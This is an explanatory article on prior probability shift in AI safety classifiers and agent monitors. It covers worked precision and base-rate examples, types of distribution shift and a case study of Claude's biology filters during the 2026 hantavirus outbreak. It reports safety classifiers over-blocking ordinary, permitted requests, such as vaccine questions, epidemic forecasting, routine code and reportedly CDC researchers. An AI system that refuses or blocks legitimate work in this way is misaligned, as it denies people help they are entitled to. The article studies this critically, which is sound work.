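# Prior probability shift in safety classifiers and AI monitors during sudden world events

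## How safety classifiers turn scores into decisions

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a request, an answer or an action is to be harmful. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents set a threshold based on past traffic, then block, reroute or review anything that scores above it. An outbreak, a war or the disclosure of a software flaw can change the traffic within hours, while the threshold stays the same. If the event changes the shares of harmful and harmless inputs, statisticians call that change prior probability shift, or prior shift.

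In May 2026, with hantavirus in the news, a user of the forum Hacker News asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude how it would develop a vaccine against the virus. According to pell, in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, the user instead received a notice that the model's safety filters had flagged the chat and that such filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats", along with an offer to use an older model. In a new session, Claude answered general questions about the virus, but the filter paused the chat again when the user asked about a vaccine.

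Lookalikes are harmless inputs that a classifier flags unusually often because they resemble harmful ones. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that to make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. A classifier can detect the resemblance to dangerous work, but it has little evidence of intent.

### Where a classifier sits and what a flag sets off

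A classifier on the request reads the user's text, and often other material, before the model answers. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 also cover stored memory, files and web search results, so a news article the model has fetched can cause a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

Other classifiers score the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one that does this in batches while the model is writing, taking the request into account. For an agent, an AI system that sends email, moves money or edits files through software tools, the natural time to run a classifier is just before each action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies classifiers that score a proposed tool call and stop it before it runs, since a payment can't be recalled.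 A safety classifier that checks an agent's actions in this way is called a monitor.

A flag is only the classifier's decision that an input is harmful. The operator decides what happens next. On Fable 5, a flagged request normally goes to a less capable Claude model, with a notice to the user. If the user has switched off this handoff, the chat pauses instead. The block can also come midway through an answer.

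In a two-stage system, the first flag only sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran such a system on a month of real Claude traffic. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, or fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. The first stage could use a low threshold because a wrong flag only led to extra computing.

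A mistaken flag does more harm when it blocks an action. One monitor that Ray tested cut successful attacks on an agent from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%. However, it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

### Error rates, precision and the base rate

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests in a day and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all inputs that are harmful, is then 0.1%. It is also called the prior probability because it is the chance that a request is harmful before anyone looks at it.

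Two rates describe how the classifier behaves at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. If it flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests, the rate is 90% and the other 10 are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Here it is 1%, or 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
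| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. In this example it is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Reviewers see about eleven harmless requests for every harmful one, even though the classifier correctly classifies 99% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. The chance that a flagged input is harmful equals the chance that an input is both harmful and flagged, divided by the chance that it is flagged at all. Write π for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. A share π × TPR of all inputs is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π) × FPR is harmless and flagged, so

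precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The same relation is easier to use as odds. Among flagged inputs, the ratio of harmful to harmless is

π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

The first factor describes the traffic and the second describes the classifier. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds by 90, but the odds start at only 1 to 999. If the base rate were 1% and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 48%. At the example's base rate of 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

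Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 300 of every 1,000 inputs scored 0.3 are harmful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a paper on medical prediction, notes that calibration alone is of little use. A model that gave every input the same score, equal to the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. The paper also shows that a decision at one fixed threshold needs good calibration only at that threshold. Inputs that score above it must have a true risk above it, and inputs that score below it must have a true risk below it.

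Many safety classifiers may not produce calibrated scores. Some are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", and engineers use the probability of "unsafe" as the score. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 safety classifiers in *POLY-GUARD* and declined to use such scores because they saw no clear evidence that the scores were calibrated. A score of 0.9 from such a model ranks an input above one that scores 0.6, but does not by itself mean a 90% chance of harm.

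### How developers choose the threshold

A higher threshold produces fewer false positives and more misses. Developers choose a threshold by scoring a held-out sample (inputs kept out of training) and comparing the errors each candidate threshold would have produced.

The simplest way to set a threshold is to fix the false-positive rate in advance. With 10,000 harmless requests and a target of 1%, the developer sorts the scores and puts the threshold just below the hundredth highest. Cunningham and colleagues similarly set their thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

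Estimating rates this small takes large samples. For an earlier version of the system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals on 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's traffic. That is 19 conversations, and another sample of the same size could easily have given 13 or 25.

Setting a threshold to limit the miss rate is harder still, because harmful examples are scarce. Ray tried this with 23 classifiers and 35 harmful instructions, using about half of the instructions to set the threshold in each trial. The method, conformal calibration, can guarantee a limit on the average miss rate from a finite sample, but guaranteeing a limit of 5% requires at least 19 harmful examples. With only 17 or 18, all 23 classifiers had to block everything to meet the guarantee. At a limit of 10%, one classifier missed 1% of the harmful instructions and blocked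 78% of the harmless ones.

Other developers weigh the harm of a wrongful block against the harm of a miss. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their classifiers are probes, small models that read the internal activity of the chatbot's network and so need very little compute. The researchers gave a false positive on an ordinary prompt ten times the weight of a miss, because attacks are very rare in real traffic, and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts in the final test and missed 8.6% of short attack requests. When they cut the weight of a miss to a fifth of its earlier value, the same design flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts and missed 16.7% of the attacks. Which setting is better depends on how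 bad each error is, which the data don't show. If the scores are calibrated, the weights given to the two errors directly determine the threshold.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. It uses the term "safety margin" for the very probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can improve both error rates at once.

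### Error rates in recent evaluations

The example's 1% false-positive rate is realistic for ordinary prompts. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. Two other classifiers flagged one and three of the same prompts but missed more attacks.

True-positive rates vary more. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares several models at thresholds that flag no more than 5% of safe items. The best model catches 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful answers, while the runners-up catch about 66% of each. Models with similar summary scores can still perform very differently at a particular threshold. A DeepSeek model nearly matches the best model on requests by F1, which combines precision and true-positive rate (88.5% against 88.8%), but it catches 46.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit.

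Even the top-scoring classifier has much lower precision at a realistic base rate. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a true-positive rate of 78.6% and a false-positive rate of 5% give a precision of 94%. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the same rates give a precision of 1.5%. Benchmark precision figures therefore don't apply to a deployed system, because benchmarks usually contain a far larger share of harmful material than real traffic does. Kang and colleagues, for example, built theirs to be about half harmful. The true-positive and false-positive rates carry over better, provided the inputs are similar.

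A classifier's error rates depend heavily on the subject. Kang and colleagues tested classifiers in eight domains, from finance to cybersecurity. LlamaGuard 4, a later version of Meta's classifier, caught 75.9% of the harmful cybersecurity inputs but 3.8% of the inputs that broke rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. Part of the gap probably comes from what Meta trained it to look for, since few developers define harm with the AI Act in mind.

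False positive rates varied just as much across categories. For each harmful example, Kang and colleagues generated a safe one on the same topic with the opposite intent, so the safe examples resemble harmful ones. Among the safe examples for Instagram's rules, LlamaGuard 4 flagged 3.8% of those about sexual solicitation and 36.8% of those about intellectual property, with an average of 15.7% across all categories. These rates greatly overestimate false positives in everyday traffic, where most requests resemble nothing dangerous, but they are a better guide to a day when many safe requests resemble harmful ones.

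### What the threshold takes for granted

Every method of setting a threshold on a held-out sample assumes that future traffic will resemble the sample. Flores and colleagues state explicitly that an accuracy result is valid only if the data in use follow the same distribution as the evaluation data. A false-positive rate is an average over the harmless inputs in the sample, so a different mixture of harmless inputs gives a different rate.

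The assumption is only roughly true even in quiet times. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold for 0.1% refusals on WildChat, but the refusal rate on Anthropic's real traffic was lower, at 0.038% with one classifier system and 0.073% with another. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold on a sample of ordinary prompts and short attacks that included no harmless security questions resembling attacks. In testing, the selected probe flagged 6.7% of such questions and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. They considered occasional flags of this kind acceptable, which is reasonable as long as few people ask such questions.

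An operator may not notice when the assumption fails. Scores and flags are available immediately, but the true labels, which record whether each input was harmful, arrive late or never. A user whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it, accept the weaker model or give up. Anthropic asks users to report wrongful blocks, but those who do are not a random sample. Misses are harder to detect, because an unflagged input normally gets no review and a successful misuse may be discovered months later or not at all. Expert labelling also takes time. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity specialists to distinguish attacks from inputs that only resembled them.

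The number of flags is visible, but a rise in it can have more than one cause. Suppose that in the example above the daily count rises overnight from 1,089 to 2,088 while total traffic stays at 100,000. Lookalikes may have pushed the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, which would lower precision to about 4%. Or the error rates may be unchanged and harmful requests may have risen from 100 to about 1,220, which would raise precision to 53%. In the first case, a stricter filter would mostly block more innocent people. In the second, a looser filter would let through more harmful requests when they had already become about twelve times as common.

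## Prior shift and other ways an event can change traffic

To separate these two causes of a jump in flags, statisticians look at how inputs and classes vary together. Write X for an input, such as the text of a message, and Y for its true class, harmful or harmless. P stands for probabilities in the past traffic on which the developer set the threshold, and Q for probabilities after the event. The chance of seeing a particular input together with a particular class factors in two ways:

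P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

P(Y) gives the share of each class, so P(Y = harmful) is the base rate. P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs within a class, and P(X) is the distribution of all traffic. P(Y | X) is the chance that a given input is harmful. The main kinds of shift differ in which of these four an event changes.

### Three kinds of shift

Under prior shift, often called label shift, the class proportions change, Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y). The textbook example is an epidemic. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting’s On the Application of ROC Analysis*, note that more people fall ill as an infection spreads, but its symptoms occur in the same relative proportions unless the organism mutates. A safety classifier would face prior shift if the release of a cheap hacking tool multiplied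 the number of attackers by ten, but the attackers' requests and everyone else's read the same as before.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes (Q(X) ≠ P(X)), but the probability that a given input is harmful stays the same (Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X)). For example, when a war starts, a social media filter may receive many more photographs of wounded people, but the number posted doesn't affect whether a particular photograph breaks the platform's rule on gore.

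Under concept shift, the boundary between harmful and harmless moves, so that Q(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X). For example, if the platform decides during the same war to remove posts that reveal troop positions, a convoy photograph that counted as harmless last week now counts as harmful, even though the photograph is the same.

A change in P(Y | X) does not establish concept shift, because prior shift changes it too. As Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) explain in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, a person with symptoms is more likely to have the disease during an outbreak, even though the disease produces the same symptoms as before. The disease has become more common, but its definition has not changed.

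The plausibility of prior shift depends partly on whether the class causes the observed features or the features determine the class. A disease causes its symptoms, so the number of patients can change without any change in the symptoms the disease produces. Fawcett and Flach contrast this with a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and their schedule is free. If the golfer starts to play more often, the weather or the schedule must have changed, and the days without golf probably look different too. Both directions occur in safety classification. If "harmful" means that the sender intends harm, the intent shapes the text, as a disease shapes symptoms. The text determines the class if "harmful" means that it breaks a written policy, just as weather and schedule determine whether the golfer plays. Many labelling schemes mix the two definitions.

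### What stays fixed when only the base rate changes

Under pure prior shift, a classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates do not change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves this. The classifier is a fixed function of the input, so at a given threshold it flags a fixed set of inputs. The true-positive rate is the probability that a harmful input falls in that set. If the distribution of harmful inputs stays the same, that probability does too. The same argument for harmless inputs shows that the false-positive rate does not change. The result holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or its scores cannot be interpreted as probabilities.

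Precision and calibration do change, because both depend on the base rate. An input that scores 0.3 on a calibrated classifier has odds of 3 to 7 of being harmful. When the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the odds for every input increase about tenfold. The same input now has an 81% chance of being harmful, but the classifier still scores it 0.3. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that in general no classifier can be well calibrated for two samples whose base rates differ in this way.

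Since all the odds increase by the same factor, their order stays the same. The AUC, a standard measure of ranking quality, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Prior shift does not change the AUC, and Tasche (2025) derives a necessary test from this in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*. If the AUC has changed, the shift was not pure prior shift. Computing the AUC directly requires labelled examples from after the event, which an operator seldom has in the first days.

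Covariate shift has nearly the opposite effects. If each score was the correct probability for its input, it remains correct, and the classifier stays calibrated. The error rates usually change, because they are averages over inputs and the mix of inputs has changed.

| | What changes | What stays fixed | Error rates | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | Shares of the classes | Inputs within each class | Fixed | Lost |
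| Covariate shift | Which inputs arrive | Chance that a given input is harmful | Usually change | Kept, if each score was correct for its input |
| Concept shift | Which inputs count as harmful | Often the inputs themselves | Change | Lost |

### Why lookalikes break the definition

The proof that error rates stay fixed assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, which critics doubted early on. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that nobody should expect stable performance when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies vary at different rates. Fawcett and Flach thought the criticism too broad, but they conceded this point with an example from their own work on mobile phone fraud. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies. If a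 promotion brings in teenagers, their share of the legitimate class rises, and the false alarm rate may change even though no individual customer behaves differently.

Doctors call the same problem the spectrum effect. Few medical markers are specific to one disease, so similar conditions produce false positives. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, illustrate this with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in patients with sore throats and similar complaints. In one trial, researchers compare infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic. The test detects 97% of infections and wrongly flags 3% of the controls. In a second trial, in the general population, the same test detects 72% and wrongly flags 8%. If one patient in ten has a bacterial infection, a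 positive result means a 78% chance of infection at the first trial's rates and 50% at the second's. Orthopaedic patients are easy for a throat test to classify correctly, so using them as controls overstates its accuracy.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between how common a disease was and how the test performed. For each percentage point increase in prevalence, specificity (the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears) fell by 0.1% to 0.5%. These effects are moderate and were measured across studies rather than before and after a sudden event, but they show that a test's error rates can vary with the base rate.

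The harmless inputs to a safety classifier are likewise a mixture. Most are ordinary, such as recipes, homework and office email, and a small share are lookalikes. If λ is the share of lookalikes among harmless inputs, then

false-positive rate = λ × (flag rate for lookalikes) + (1 − λ) × (flag rate for ordinary inputs).

A world event changes λ. News of an outbreak prompts nurses, journalists and worried parents to ask about a pathogen, most of them for the first time. Each kind of harmless message may look the same as before, but the harmless class as a whole looks different because the mix has changed. This violates the condition Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y).

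González and colleagues classify a surge in a hidden subclass as local covariate shift. That description only partly fits a surge of lookalikes. If it were always possible to tell from the text whether a message was harmful, the surge would leave P(Y | X) unchanged, and a perfect scorer would need no adjustment. But a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can send the same question word for word. If one attacker used to send such a question for every four researchers, and researchers become twenty times as numerous, the chance that the sender is an attacker falls from 20% to about 1%. For unrelated questions, that chance hardly changes. The surge is therefore neither pure prior shift nor pure covariate shift, and applying a single correction to every score would not restore calibration.

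### A worked example

A hypothetical chat service receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful, 1,000 are lookalikes and the rest are ordinary. Its classifier flags 90% of the harmful messages, 20% of the lookalikes and 0.05% of the ordinary ones. Then an outbreak makes the news and lookalikes rise to 20,000 a day, while the number of harmful messages and the total stay the same.

| | Flag rate | Messages before | Flags before | Messages after | Flags after |
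|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Lookalike | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Ordinary | 0.05% | 998,900 | 499 | 979,900 | 490 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | 789 | 1,000,000 | 4,580 |

Before the event, the service has about 790 flags a day, of which 90 are correct, a precision of 11%. Afterwards, it has about 4,580 flags a day and precision falls to 2%. The false-positive rate rises from 0.07% to 0.45%. After the surge, lookalikes make up only 2% of the traffic but 87% of the flags.

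If the event had instead caused pure prior shift, with harmful messages increasing twentyfold to 2,000 and harmless messages keeping their usual mix, the service would have had about 2,500 flags. The false-positive rate would have stayed at 0.07%, and precision would have risen to 72%.

An operator who counts 4,580 flags and assumes that the false-positive rate is still 0.07% will conclude that about 4,300 harmful messages arrived, when the true number is 100. Methods that estimate a new base rate from fixed error rates make this mistake if lookalikes have surged. Collecting more unlabelled traffic doesn't by itself show whether harmful messages or lookalikes have surged. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, notes that prior shift and covariate shift are indistinguishable when the new data carry no labels, so the choice between them must rest on outside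 knowledge. An alarm on the scores has a similar limit because it responds to the mix of classes as well as to changes in wording, as Leong (2026) acknowledges in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, which reports experiments with safety classifiers.

The size of the effect depends on how much more often the classifier flags harmless lookalikes than ordinary harmless messages. In the example, it flags lookalikes 400 times as often. The probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged them only about ten times as often, 6.7% against 0.7%. If harmless security questions resembling attacks rose from 0.1% to 2% of harmless traffic, the probe's false-positive rate would rise only from 0.71% to 0.82%. The relative increase is larger for a classifier that hardly ever flags ordinary messages, because nearly all of its false positives are lookalikes, which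 an event can multiply.

Suppose that a stricter threshold flags 60% of the harmful messages, 1% of the lookalikes and 0.001% of the ordinary ones. It produces 80 flags with a precision of 75% on a normal day, and 270 flags a day with a precision of 22% during the surge. It misses 40 harmful messages a day, compared with 10 at the original threshold. The false-positive rate still rises about tenfold during the surge, from 0.002% to 0.021%.

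### Three classes instead of two

The prior-shift assumption can hold again if messages are divided into three classes, harmful, lookalike and ordinary. In the example, the event changed only how many messages belonged to each class. The flag rate for each class stayed the same, so the false-positive rate changed only because the proportions did. González and colleagues illustrate the general point with plankton. Ecologists often group many species into a few broad classes, which can hide an increase in one species. If they counted each species separately, the change would be ordinary prior shift.

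In *Domain Adaptation in Highly Imbalanced and Overlapping Datasets*, Ber and Haramaty (2020) tested a version of this idea on Israeli health records covering eight respiratory conditions. They altered the data so that both the frequency of each condition and its typical symptoms differed between the old sample and the new one, then estimated how common each condition was in the new sample. The average error score was 0.31 with no correction and 0.18 or 0.22, depending on the variant, with a correction that assumed pure prior shift. It fell to 0.12 when they sorted patients into five groups by their symptoms and corrected within each group. They formed the groups by automatic clustering, so nobody had to name the subclasses in advance.

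Topic is a natural way to divide a safety classifier's traffic, because software can identify it from a message's text. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes models in which the joint distribution of the class and one other variable may change, while the distribution of the remaining inputs given those two stays fixed. In its example, a disease becomes more common in some age groups than in others but causes the same symptoms at a given age. If the variable were whether a message mentions the outbreak, the assumption would be that both harmless and harmful messages about the outbreak look the same as messages of the same class about such topics did before.

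There is a theoretical reason to expect lookalikes to be at least partly separable from ordinary messages. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) observes that a classifier would have to flag two subclasses at the same rate if their inputs had identical distributions. A classifier that flags one group at 20% and another at 0.05% must therefore be responding to some difference between them. This does not help separate lookalikes from harmful messages, a harder task whose difficulty causes the false positives.

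Splitting classes has limits. Lookalikes are also a mixture, and the 20% in the example is an average over nurses, students, novelists and others. If the 19,000 extra messages came mostly from worried members of the public, whose questions are vaguer, the classifier might flag only 5% of them, and the service would have about 1,730 flags rather than 4,580. Further division could make every group uniform, but González and colleagues note that almost any change would count as prior shift given an unlimited number of subclasses. The prior-shift assumption is informative only if the groups are few and real. Small groups also give noisy estimates, and Ber and Haramaty point out that the classifier's outputs within a very small group become so alike that they no longer distinguish the classes.

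### Hard cases

Real events usually change more than one thing at a time. Harmful requests may surge along with the lookalikes, since the same news reaches people with bad intentions. With three classes this is still prior shift, but the increase in harm is hard to see. If harmful messages in the example double to 200 during the outbreak, flags rise from 4,580 to 4,670, and 450 additional lookalikes would have added as many flags. Precision rises from 2% to 4%. It would return to the original 11% only if harmful messages increased by the same factor as the false-positive rate, about 6.4.

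The kinds of messages in the harmful class can also change. Suppose the 100 new harmful messages come from people who phrase their requests unusually, and the classifier catches only half of them. The true-positive rate then falls from 90% to 70%. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* reports that medical researchers have documented varying false-positive rates far more often than varying true-positive rates, but true-positive rates do depend on how severe the cases are. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on filters for toxic comments, warns that text as a whole may drift only modestly while a model becomes more likely to miss harmful content. In the example, harmful messages are one in ten thousand, so even a complete change in their style would barely affect the overall traffic.

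An event can change what a familiar request means. Before a software flaw is disclosed, a request for code that sends an oversized header to a certain server may be routine testing. Afterwards, the same code may be a working attack. The type of shift depends on how harm is defined. If the label reflects the content of the answer, the request has switched class, which is concept shift. If the label reflects intent, the definition is unchanged, but attackers have adopted new wording, so the inputs within the harmful class have changed. Neither case is prior shift, which would multiply the odds of harm by the same factor for every input. Here the odds have jumped for only one small group. A new threshold is a poor remedy because the dangerous request still scores below many harmless ones. González and colleagues conclude that concept shift requires further learning, possibly from newly labelled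 examples.

A provider may also revise its policy in the week of the event, which changes the correct labels even if the traffic stays the same. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) calls this rule-induced concept shift and gives the example of a bank that lowers its limit for suspicious payments from 5,000 to 3,000. Only payments between the two limits change class. A revision can affect a large share of cases. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, 10,000 of which received different labels after a policy change.

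A policy change can greatly alter measured error rates. Suppose that on a normal day the chat service in the example decides to count its 1,000 lookalikes as harmful, perhaps because the subject has become too sensitive. The classifier still flags the same 789 messages. Precision rises from 11% to 37%, because 200 flags that were mistakes are now correct, while the true-positive rate drops from 90% to 26%, because 800 of the newly harmful messages go unflagged. But the operator knows the date and text of a policy change, so it can relabel old examples under the new rules instead of waiting for errors to reveal the change.

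Replacing the classifier can change the number of daily flags even when the traffic stays the same, which can look like a shift in traffic. Lipton and colleagues assume a fixed classifier in their proof, so error rates measured on the old classifier can't be assumed to hold for the new one. Anthropic made this kind of change when it retrained the Fable 5 biology classifier in August 2026. Running both versions on the same stored day of traffic would show how much of a change in flags comes from the replacement.

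An update to the chatbot can have a similar effect on classifiers that score its answers. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) cites Eiras and colleagues (2025), who found that changes of style alone raise Llama Guard's false-positive rate; human annotators confirmed that the content was no more harmful. The paper suggests that this partly explains why its own method sometimes increased the share of answers that Llama Guard called unsafe, since the model had moved from flat refusals to discussing the topic. A provider that makes its chatbot more forthcoming about an outbreak could trigger more flags in the same way.

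The three-class repair fails when an event produces lookalikes of a kind the developer has never seen. Lipton and colleagues require every class present after the shift to have been present before it, because a developer can't measure a flag rate without examples. If the 19,000 extra lookalikes in the example are of a new kind, the classifier might flag 5% of them or 60%. The service would have about 1,730 flags with a precision of 5% in the first case, and about 12,180 with a precision of 0.7% in the second. Old data may give a rough first guess if the new lookalikes resemble earlier ones, as questions about one virus resemble questions about another. But a reliable flag rate has to come from messages that people have labelled since the event began.

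## Biology filters during the hantavirus outbreak of 2026

The cruise ship Hondius left Ushuaia, Argentina, on 1 April 2026 with 175 passengers and crew. A 70-year-old Dutch passenger fell ill on 6 April and died on board five days later, apparently of natural causes. His wife died in a Johannesburg hospital on 26 April, and a German passenger died on the ship on 2 May. Doctors first identified hantavirus in one of the patients that same day, according to *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (Stobbe, 2026). By 4 May the World Health Organization (WHO) was calling it an outbreak. Tests then showed that the cause was the Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people.

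The ship reached Tenerife on 10 May, and the WHO declared the outbreak over on 2 July, after 12 confirmed cases, one suspected case and three deaths. The outbreak was small, but Bloomberg Government's *CDC Takes Back Seat as Hantavirus Tests US Health Response* (2026), published on 11 May, describes a week-long surge of global headlines. Before 2 May, hardly anyone outside the field had a reason to ask a chatbot about hantavirus.

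### What users reported

The Hacker News post by pell about the blocked vaccine question dates from about 8 May, within a week of the first diagnosis. The question had gone to Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released shortly before. In the comments, a second user reported the same result after asking about a vaccine for the Andes virus specifically. A third had asked Claude to imagine a panel of experts on COVID models and use it to forecast the spread of hantavirus in the United States. Claude Sonnet 4.6 paused that chat with nearly the same notice, so the problem extended beyond Opus 4.7 and beyond vaccine questions.

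One commenter wondered whether the filter was reacting to the word "vaccine" or to the virus. This is only partly known, because questions about hantavirus alone passed, but nobody in the discussion reported asking how to develop a vaccine against another virus, such as measles. If the filter had paused that chat too, the pause would not have depended on the name of the virus in the news.

The commenters also disagreed about whether the blocks were mistakes. One pointed out that public health researchers openly discuss vaccine design in papers, so a general answer would give an attacker little. Another thought that nobody could tell an amateur disease researcher from a would-be bioterrorist without an interview, and that the filter was right to refuse. The first argument is strong for pell's one-sentence question, which called for a textbook answer, but weaker for detailed follow-up questions,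 where a capable model could add something the papers leave out.

Three users' reports are too few to show how often the filter made such mistakes. They also don't show that the filter became stricter during the outbreak, because a surge in questions alone could have led to the same reports.

### The report about the CDC

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, published on 27 July 2026, makes a more serious claim. It reports in one sentence that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

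The article names no source for its sentence on the CDC, and it credits the Wall Street Journal only for a different story, about the technology company Cisco's tests of chatbots. The Journal is probably also the source of the CDC sentence, because other parts of the article match the Journal's reporting on ChatGPT and biological weapons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises that reporting without mentioning the CDC.

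The Next Web doesn't report when the block happened, how many researchers it affected, which model they used or what they were trying to do. It also doesn't report any delay to their work. The CDC had a smaller role in this outbreak than in earlier ones, as Stobbe describes, and the WHO led the response. It is unclear whether the researchers used agency accounts or their own. They may not have had official access, because Anthropic and the US government were in open conflict that year over AI guardrails (eWeek, *Anthropic vs Washington*, 2026). The claim is plausible given what other users saw, but it can't be used to estimate how many public health workers the filter affected.

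### A stricter filter or more questions

Complaints about Opus 4.7 began before the outbreak was in the news. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* attributes them to an updated classifier that enforces Anthropic's usage policy. Users of the programming tool Claude Code filed more than 30 reports of wrongful flags in April 2026. The blocked material included ordinary software development, teaching material on cybersecurity and computational work on the structure of biological molecules. On the support forum of Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude, someone replied in the thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* that the new model had noticeably stricter filters than Opus 4.6 and that many people were seeing false positives on legitimate code.

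The outbreak can't explain those complaints. It may explain why people noticed the filter's treatment of vaccine questions in May, but a stricter filter would have blocked some of those questions in a month without an outbreak too. The effects of a stricter filter and an outbreak multiply. In the worked example of the chat service, the classifier flags 20% of lookalikes. Suppose it flagged only 10% before an update in April, and the outbreak then raised lookalikes from 1,000 to 20,000 a day.

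| | Lookalikes flagged on a normal day | Lookalikes flagged during the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier before the update | 100 | 2,000 |
| Classifier after the update | 200 | 4,000 |

The update doubles the number of wrongly flagged lookalikes and the outbreak multiplies it by 20, for a fortyfold rise in total. The outbreak adds 1,900 mistakes a day under the old classifier and 3,800 under the new one. Keeping the old classifier would therefore have prevented half of the mistakes made during the outbreak, even though the update added only 100 mistakes a day before the outbreak began.

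An operator could isolate the effect of the update by running stored messages through both classifiers. It could measure the effect of the outbreak by counting all messages about hantavirus, flagged or not, on the days before and after 2 May, and having people label a sample of the flagged ones.

An outside researcher could detect some changes on the provider's side by sending the same hundred biology questions to a model every day. Because the questions stay the same, any lasting change in the flags must come from the provider. Complaint counts are much less reliable, because they depend on how many people ask biology questions and how likely blocked users are to complain, as well as on how often the filter flags questions. An outbreak in the news increases the number of questions and probably also makes blocked users more likely to complain.

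Anthropic has the data needed to separate the effect of the biology filter's strictness from that of the surge in questions, but its public accounts of the filter include no daily counts, flag rates by topic or comparison of traffic before and after the outbreak. The April complaints make it very likely that strictness was part of the problem in May, but how much the surge added is unknown.

### What Anthropic's biology classifiers look for

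Anthropic has described its biology filter in most detail for Fable 5, a more capable model that it had released by early June. The filters on Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 may have worked differently in May, but the descriptions show how the company thinks about the problem.

Anthropic wants the classifier to flag clearly harmful requests and dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad ends. Its examples of dual-use subjects are virology, toxicology and molecular design. The classifier also flags requests in the safety margin, and under these rules only those count as false positives. The classifier is therefore working as intended when it blocks a virologist who asks a dual-use question for an entirely good purpose.

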